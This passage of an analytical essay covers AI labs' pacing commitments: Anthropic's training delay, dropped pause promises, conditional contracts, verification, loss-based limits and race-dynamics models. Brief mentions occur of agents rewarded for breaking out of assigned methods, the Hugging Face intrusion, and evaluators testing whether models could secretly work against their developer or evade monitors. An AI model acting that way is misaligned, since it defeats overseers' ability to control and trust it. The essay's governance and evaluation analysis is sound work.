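On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, listed other steps. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards from the teams that advance its models. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research, though Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days.

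Lifland estimated for the AI Futures Project that the postponed run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but said this was probably slightly too low. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would recover some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it. He was describing Anthropic's own schedule, which could slip by weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrived only days later.

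The waiting period could matter more, because it would apply to each new model. AI models help build their successors, so every wait also delays later models. Lifland's median estimate is that if Anthropic kept to 14 days while AI took over more and more of the research, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. But Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

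Lifland welcomed the steps, partly as practice, but thought them far too small. The AI Futures Project wants a delay of many years. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would also rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research than block models that become too capable for their safeguards, as Amodei proposes.

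A delay can be too short to make the world much safer and still show what a lab intends, just as Spence's diploma was informative without being useful. Its value as a signal depends on how much the lab loses by delaying. Suppose losing six weeks cut a lab's chance of winning from 50% to 40% if both labs raced. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the lab's expected payoff would fall by 8. A bold lab would accept that loss if it were sure of fooling its rival, but not for a one-in-ten chance of doing so. If Lifland is right about how little time Anthropic is losing, the actual loss could be far below 8.

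Investors don't seem to have thought the delay would cost Anthropic much. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic had been public for only eleven days and the shares may have risen for other reasons. A reputation for care can also help a company recruit. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If caution attracts recruits and customers, even a lab willing to take large risks has reason to look cautious.

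Outsiders also can't tell when the training run would otherwise have started. One commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post about the delay wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause, given how publicly the chief executive had announced it. A third pointed to the staff transfers as a further sacrifice. The transfers are probably the most informative part of the announcement, since losing those people would hurt a lab most if it planned to race. The lab could move them back, but they would notice.

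Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this was true on some occasions but not others, and that the company had sometimes been forced into the right choice.

### What became of earlier promises

Labs have made promises about slowing down before. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for safety. It promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This would typically happen once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

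OpenAI never invoked the clause. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it would have had to judge for itself whether a competitor was careful enough to deserve its help. The principles it published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026). In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change, which is much easier than keeping its other promises.

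Anthropic made a more precise promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic later dropped this commitment, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the phrase when it reported the change.

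Anthropic (2026) credits this promise with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated with other safeguards in May 2025. But Anthropic also loosened the policy. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger in advance. In May 2025, the same month it activated the stricter safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to withstand.

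On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. It explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member contrasted the more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Fearon's terms, Anthropic had tied its hands, but it chose to rewrite the policy before its models reached the levels that would require the strictest safeguards.

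Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Yet nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run for safety reasons, although its policy no longer required it to. Its written promises have been a poor guide to its behaviour, which has sometimes fallen short of them and sometimes gone beyond them.

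In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and labelling AI-made content, but they did not promise to slow down. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored these companies and nine later signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero for protecting their model weights. A company that protected its weights without disclosing it would also have scored zero, so some may have behaved better than their scores suggest.

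The labs kept these promises best when they had to give up little to do so or when the promises matched what they already wanted to do. A rival should therefore put little weight on a promise that a lab can rewrite by itself, especially if the lab has not yet had to give up much to keep it.

### Promises that depend on what others do

A lab can avoid slowing down alone by making a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if named others do the same. But the wording matters. If two labs each say "we will slow down when the other does", both can keep their word without ever slowing down, because neither has to go first.

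An assurance contract solves this by binding each party only if the other signs. In crowdfunding, for example, backers pledge money towards a target, and the website charges them only if pledges reach it by a certain date. The researchers' pledge to stop work together has the same structure.

Suppose two labs publish the same text. Each promises that if the other signs by 1 March, it will start no training run above an agreed size before 1 September and will let the same inspectors examine its computing records. Each promise depends on the other lab's signature, which everyone can see straight away, whereas a slowdown might take months to confirm. Because the text names the parties, neither lab can later say that it was waiting for a third company. The dates set when both labs have to start and when they are free to go on racing, and the inspectors can verify that they are complying.

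If a cautious lab signs and its rival doesn't, the contract lapses and both race, which gives the cautious lab −60, the same as if it hadn't signed. If it had slowed down first instead, it would have got −90. If both sign and comply, it gets 39. So a cautious lab loses nothing by signing, as long as the other signatory can be trusted.

The bold lab would sign too, because it could then race in secret. It gets 20 if it doesn't sign, 47 if it signs and complies, and 64 if it signs and cheats. The cautious lab would then be slowing down alone. The contract removes the cautious lab's fear that nobody else will agree to slow down, but not its fear that the other lab is lying. The cautious lab still has to be 39% sure that its partner will comply, and the signature doesn't make it any surer if a bold lab would sign as readily as a cautious one.

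Adding a penalty helps only if cheats are likely to be caught. If the bold lab were certain to lose 40 for cheating, it would comply, because it would get 47 by complying and 24 by cheating. If inspectors had only a 40% chance of catching it, the average penalty would be 16, and cheating would get it 48, slightly more than complying. Two cautious labs wouldn't need a penalty, because neither wants to race if the other slows down, but they may not know this about each other.

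### What the labs have offered

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the leaders of three competing labs supported him within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis thought that the details needed work but that "the direction is correct". All three were talking about what the industry should do, and none said that his own company would slow down if the others did, or what would convince him that they had.

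When labs have given conditions for slowing down, these have mostly depended on their own judgement. In August OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model because of possibly critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman said the company had always intended to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The pause was more than talk, since Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that it had no need to slow down. But a rival can't trigger this kind of promise by slowing down.

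Anthropic has published more specific conditions in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. They apply to models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that coincide with automated research doubling the speed of AI progress. The table compares OpenAI's old clause and the invented contract with the two commitments that could delay a model.

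| Promise | Trigger | Parties | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Any such rival | None | OpenAI's judgement |
| Anthropic, if it is ahead | No competitor will soon have such a model | Anthropic alone | None | "Clear evidence", in Anthropic's judgement |
| Anthropic, if rivals are safe | All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | All such competitors | None | "Strong evidence", in Anthropic's judgement |
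| Invented contract | The other lab signs | Two named labs | 1 March | Inspectors see computing records |

If Anthropic is ahead, it promises to delay its models until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. By Amodei's account, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so this may seldom apply. Its other commitment would require it to delay its models until it matched its competitors' safety. That depends on how safe the competitors are, so if OpenAI and Google DeepMind halved their speed tomorrow without being able to show that their models were safe, Anthropic would not have to do anything. A single careless competitor with a powerful enough model would also release Anthropic from this commitment.

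Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply. It also leaves itself free to pause in other circumstances. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would find this document more useful than any of the September statements, but it still wouldn't know what it had to do to make Anthropic slow down too.

### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thought that the labs were asking for too much in return for caution. Berkowitz reported that on the night of Amodei's September essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suited the companies. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin,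 2026) reports his simpler suggestion, that labs worried about superintelligence should just "agree not to build it". He rejected both an exemption from antitrust law and an approval process that would replace product liability.

Two days later he called safety a basic duty that companies shouldn't use as a bargaining chip, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview. But he was open to rules on transparency and audits, as long as the auditors had no ties to the labs.

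If Sacks meant that each lab should slow down alone, his test can't distinguish sincere labs from insincere ones. A cautious lab that expects its rival to race gets −60 by racing and −90 by pacing, so it would race, and so would a bold lab. OpenAI and Anthropic could both fail the test and still want to slow down.

Asking labs to agree with each other is a fairer test. A cautious lab has little reason to refuse a contract that inspectors can enforce and that lapses if its rival doesn't sign. If one lab published such a contract and the other refused to sign, the refusal would be informative, unless the other lab had a good reason under competition law. Amodei answered in November with proposals for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic was taking on its own.

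## Can rivals check that a promise is being kept?

The bold lab in the continuing example would sign an agreement to slow down and then race in secret, because racing alone is worth 64 to it and pacing together only 47. This assumes that the labs choose only once. If they choose again every month, and each can find out what the other has done, the bold lab also has to consider how its rival will react.

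### How soon a lab has to catch a cheat

Suppose the payoffs arrive monthly. The bold lab gets 47 a month while both labs pace, 64 while it races alone and 20 while both race. Each lab paces until it discovers that the other has been racing, and from then on it races too. The threat to race is believable because, in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab whose rival is racing does better by racing too.

If discovery takes k months, a cheat gains 17 a month for k months and then loses 27 a month for ever. Let d be the weight that a lab gives to next month relative to this one. The gain is worth 17(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) and the loss 27d^k/(1 − d), so cheating doesn't pay if 27d^k is at least 17(1 − d^k). This simplifies to:

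d^k ≥ 17/44, or about 0.39

With d = 0.9, cheating becomes worthwhile if discovery takes more than about nine months. The limit falls to about four months with d = 0.8 and only one month with d = 0.5.

Quick enough checking therefore turns a true prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem in the strict sense. It is now stable for both labs to pace under threat of retaliation, and also for both to race. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Statements of intent, which were useless to the bold lab when it chose only once, can matter again.

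The value of d depends on a lab's patience about money and on the chance that the race ends for some other reason, perhaps because a third company wins or a government takes over. A lab that sees a 10% chance of this every month should act as if d were 0.9, even if it is perfectly patient about money. At that d, a payoff a year away is worth only 28% of what it would be worth today. Ordinary business discounting alone would put d near 0.99, which allows almost eight years for discovery.

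The retaliation needn't be permanent. With d = 0.9, three months of racing are enough to deter the bold lab if discovery takes three months, but eight are needed if it takes six. Shorter punishments are safer when the evidence is unreliable. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of producing a false accusation, and one accusation restarts the race permanently, the agreement has only a 54% chance of surviving its first year.

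Checking also helps cautious labs, which are in an assurance game. A cautious lab that trusts a rival that doesn't pace gets −90 a month instead of −60, but only until it finds out. If that takes three months and d is 0.9, the lab needs to be only about 9% sure that its rival will pace, compared with 39% if it had to choose once and for all.

### A lead that ends the game

All this assumes that the rival can still retaliate when it discovers the cheating. Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a side a few months behind might stay behind permanently is a serious objection. If the cheat already has superintelligence by then, the rival can't do it much harm by racing, however hard it tries.

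Suppose there is a chance w that the cheating lab has won outright by the time it is discovered and will keep getting 64 a month. The condition for keeping the promise becomes d^k(1 − w) ≥ 17/44. With d = 0.9 and six months to discovery (k = 6), the bold lab cheats if w is above 27%. If winning outright brings it the whole prize, worth 100 a month, it cheats if w is above 15%.

No lead has been decisive so far, but recursive self-improvement could turn a few months' head start into a much larger one. Checks would then have to work faster than they do today, so labs that want to rely on them should set them up before AI does most of the research.

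### What outsiders can see

Rivals can most easily watch when a lab releases a model, but they learn little from this about what it is building. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that data Anthropic published in December revealed three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A lab could keep a promise to stop releasing models and still improve them as fast as before.

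Computing power is harder to conceal, since big data centres need land, chips and a lot of electricity. But from outside, a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions. The size of a training run is also a poor guide to how capable the model will be. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Inspectors looking only for runs above that size would have missed these models.

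Caputo (2025) warned of a related problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Governments were writing laws on the assumption that better AI would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were also getting gains by letting models reason for longer before answering. The paper's suggestion that pretraining might be hitting a wall has since proved wrong, but its warning against measuring only one source of progress still applies.

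### Inspectors inside the labs

Embedded evaluators can look at what a lab does before it releases anything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

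In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions. A rival checking a promise to slow down would want this information, but would have to rely on the evaluators to examine it.

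METR published its first results under the new arrangement on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it was confidential and might help competitors move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material.

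Despite these limits, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Rivals have more reason to believe evaluators who are willing to disagree publicly with the company they review.

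OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines these agreements in detail. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

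OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of evaluators but judged that they got less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

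These evaluators mostly assess whether models are dangerous. To check whether a lab is keeping to an agreed speed, they would need to know that it had shown them all its training runs. They could add up the computing time of the runs they had seen, compare it with the lab's total, and ask the lab to explain any large gap. Redactions would matter less for this kind of check, because an evaluator could report each month whether the lab had started a forbidden run without revealing how it trains its models.

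### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

An agreement also has to define what counts as going too fast. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers could track progress by how well their models predict text. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods draw on the intelligence that comes from one fairly simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of text.

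During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next in text it had not seen. Lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of about 0.92, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as loss.

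OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. For example, the labs might agree not to train any model with a loss below 0.70 until their monitors could catch a stated share of attempts at sabotage. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone. The 0.70 figure and the sabotage test are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. Pachocki left the details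 open and did not say who would decide whether a lab had complied.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, a lab would need more than three years to get from 0.76 to 0.69. At the later rate it would need about five months, so the whole fall could happen between two measurements if inspectors measured loss only twice a year.

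The size of the acceleration depends on how one draws the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, and that two indexes combining many capability tests show no similar break. METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Improving this skill can raise test scores while barely changing loss.

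gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offered a duller explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was now catching up, with two years of research and plenty of unused computing power to draw on. This fits the history of the company's models quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, the fall may slow once OpenAI has caught up, and a limit based on the recent trend could be badly placed.

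### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said Anthropic was "responding in kind". The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because each lab tests its models on its own code, but outsiders can compare the slopes. Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

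Kaplan thought loss was an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most obvious is that it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, reproduces some of the evidence, using the capability index in Anthropic's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
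| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. Anthropic found the same thing in its own models, three of which had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A lab could therefore stay within a loss limit and still improve its models a lot.

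Labs can also change the number without changing the model's abilities much, by altering how they train it or how they format the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would spot this at once. They might have more trouble with a lab that changed how it split text into tokens or trained its models to predict several tokens together, because the lab might have a good reason for either change.

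Kaplan still worried that a limit on pretraining would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This is plausible after the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned methods. Anthropic would prefer to combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what matters, but a rival would find them harder to check than a single score on a fixed test.

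### What else could the labs limit?

Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of Pachocki's rule, in which no lab trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They find it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways to build still smarter AI without crossing the loss limit.

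They also worry about an "overhang", progress that a lab has made but isn't using. Under a loss limit, researchers would keep finding better training methods. Thieves could steal these, or the lab could use them all at once when the limit ended, and the frontier might jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic raised the same concern.

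The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research. This would restrict reinforcement learning and the search for better methods as well as pretraining, so a lab would gain less by shifting effort between them. It would create an overhang too, because the lab would still own the chips and could return them to research. A rival could estimate a lab's total number of chips from outside, but would need inspectors to find out how many were being used for research.

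A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, delays the use of each new model to build the next one. Larsen and colleagues note that this leaves the lab with finished models it could start using at any moment. A rival would need to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model, and inspectors could get both dates from internal records. The lab might still argue that a slightly improved version of an old model wasn't new, so the rule would have to cover small improvements too.

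With a safety case, a lab may proceed only if it can argue convincingly in writing that a model is safe. This is closest to what the public cares about, but Larsen and colleagues think it is easier to game than a loss limit because it doesn't rest on a concrete number. METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence but disagreed about whether Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold. If a rival used such a judgement to decide when to retaliate, an honest disagreement could restart the race.

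| Measure | What a rival could confirm | How a lab could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on loss | Scores on a shared test that auditors run | Improve reinforcement learning, or make the score look worse |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Total chips from outside, and their use through inspectors | Disguise research as work for customers |
| Waiting period | Dates in internal records, through inspectors | Call a new model a minor update |
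| Safety case | That the lab wrote one, and what reviewers thought of it | Find lenient reviewers |

A cap on computing power seems the best basis for an agreement between two labs that don't trust each other, because inspectors can check it continuously and it covers most ways of improving a model. A loss limit would be a useful addition. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test for all the labs, which would make their scores comparable. They favour even an imperfect limit, partly because labs could amend it later. They also argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand.

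### Did one disclosure lead to another?

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the curve "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and it might help weaker competitors as well as Anthropic. Anthropic answered within twelve days, and Kaplan said that the answer was a response.

The timing makes this more convincing. On 5 November Anthropic was redacting evidence, saying the evidence could help other developers. A month later it published its loss curve since 2023, including models nobody outside the company knew about. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the redacted METR report contained these loss figures. He had no inside information, but if he was right, Anthropic released something it had withheld a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI's disclosure is the most likely reason.

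Public pressure probably helped. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its figures or explain why not. Anthropic relies on its reputation for safety, so silence would have been awkward. A lab that cared less about such a reputation might have studied OpenAI's curve and published nothing.

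Disclosure is also much easier to reciprocate than a slowdown. OpenAI could see immediately that Anthropic had answered, and Anthropic risked nothing by letting OpenAI go first. Labs that agreed to slow down would have to wait weeks or months to learn whether the others had done so, and if the others hadn't, they would fall behind in the meantime.

The labs' promises about evaluators are a less encouraging example. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access the same day, but the agreements OpenAI signed two months later gave evaluators less access than he had promised.

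## Can openness make the race more dangerous?

OpenAI's loss curve could help inspectors enforce an agreement, but it also shows competitors how close they are to overtaking the company. Without an agreement, they may respond by speeding up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race in which teams sometimes take bigger risks when they know more about each other's abilities, or even about their own.

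### A race between teams of unequal ability

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster, so a safety level of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this chance.

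A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with haste. If μ is small, a mediocre team can win by dropping its precautions.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take full precautions, so the risk of disaster is zero. A team that lowered its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it already wins half the time, and a 1% risk of ruining those wins would cancel that gain. With n teams, the safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1.

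If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the safety level is half the team's capability. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8, because it will probably win and doesn't want a disaster to spoil the victory. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, because it will probably lose anyway. The more capable team always wins, and the average risk of disaster is 33%.

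If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to 1. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6 and its rival's is 1.4. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.8, the rival could win with a level of 0.5. The leader would then have to cut its precautions, and the two teams would keep cutting in turn until the rival had none left. At that point the leader would win with a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. If the rival's capability were only 0.4, the leader could take full precautions and still win. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is 42%, compared with 33% when each team knows only its own capability.

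### Why enmity matters

These teams are bitter enemies, which most labs presumably aren't. In the continuing example, the bold and cautious labs each get 100 for winning, 0 if the rival wins safely, and −L in a catastrophe. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, e is therefore 100/(100 + L), which is 0.5 for the bold lab and about 0.17 for the cautious one. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two identical labs.

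| Labs | Own capability known, μ = 1 | Both known, μ = 1 | Own capability known, μ = 4 | Both known, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter enemies (e = 1) | 67% | 67% | 8% | 23% |
| Bold (L = 100) | 56% | 42% | 5% | 12% |
| Cautious (L = 500) | 43% | 16% | 3% | 4% |

Openness makes two cautious labs much safer when a less able lab can easily win by hurrying (μ = 1). When ability matters much more than haste (μ = 4), openness makes every pair of labs less safe, though only very slightly for the cautious pair. If labs keep their capabilities secret, a winner takes large risks only when it is weak, and a weak lab wins only if its rival is weak too. Such wins quickly become rare as μ grows. If capabilities are public, the danger comes from having a rival close behind, and close races become rare more slowly.

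Openness is therefore harmful mainly in races that would otherwise have been fairly safe. It leaves two bold labs worse off only if the risk under secrecy is below 27%, and two cautious labs only if that risk is below about 6%.

The number of competitors can matter more than openness. With five bitter enemies instead of two, and μ = 2, the risk is 60% if nobody knows anything and about 67% in the other two cases.

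The teams in this model also can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement needs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to each other, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because labs trying to keep a deal need to see each other's progress, while labs without a deal may use the same information to decide how much safety work to skip.

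### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two rival states, i and j, each state's score k is still its capability minus its safety level, but the probability that state i wins is:

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

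Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10.

Disclosure lowers the average risk when the race is not very decisive, but raises it when the race is highly decisive, enmity is high and ability matters enough compared with haste. In the model's main example, enmity is 0.9 and the importance of ability relative to haste (μ) is 1.44. Disclosure then starts to raise the risk when the decisiveness of the race (m) reaches about 6, a level at which a competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

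The harm from disclosure can still be small. If the higher score always wins, the risk under these settings is about 49% with or without disclosure. If μ were 3 instead, disclosure would raise the risk from 13% to 27%.

These are averages, and any one disclosure may have the opposite effect. Revealing a wide gap gives both sides less reason to cut corners, while revealing a narrow one gives them more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, a larger gap makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous.

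A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take to build. It then spent heavily, and later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

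The leading American AI labs are probably moving in the same direction, since recursive self-improvement could make even their small leads decisive. Without an agreement, this is close to the worst time for them to publish exactly how capable their unreleased models are. But they already know from each other's products that the race is close, so secrecy may not calm them much.

### What players did when they fell behind

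Both models assume that teams calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in 2026, looked at how people behave. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced the company by one step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by one and a half. Unsafe also brought higher immediate earnings. If only one player chose it, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6.

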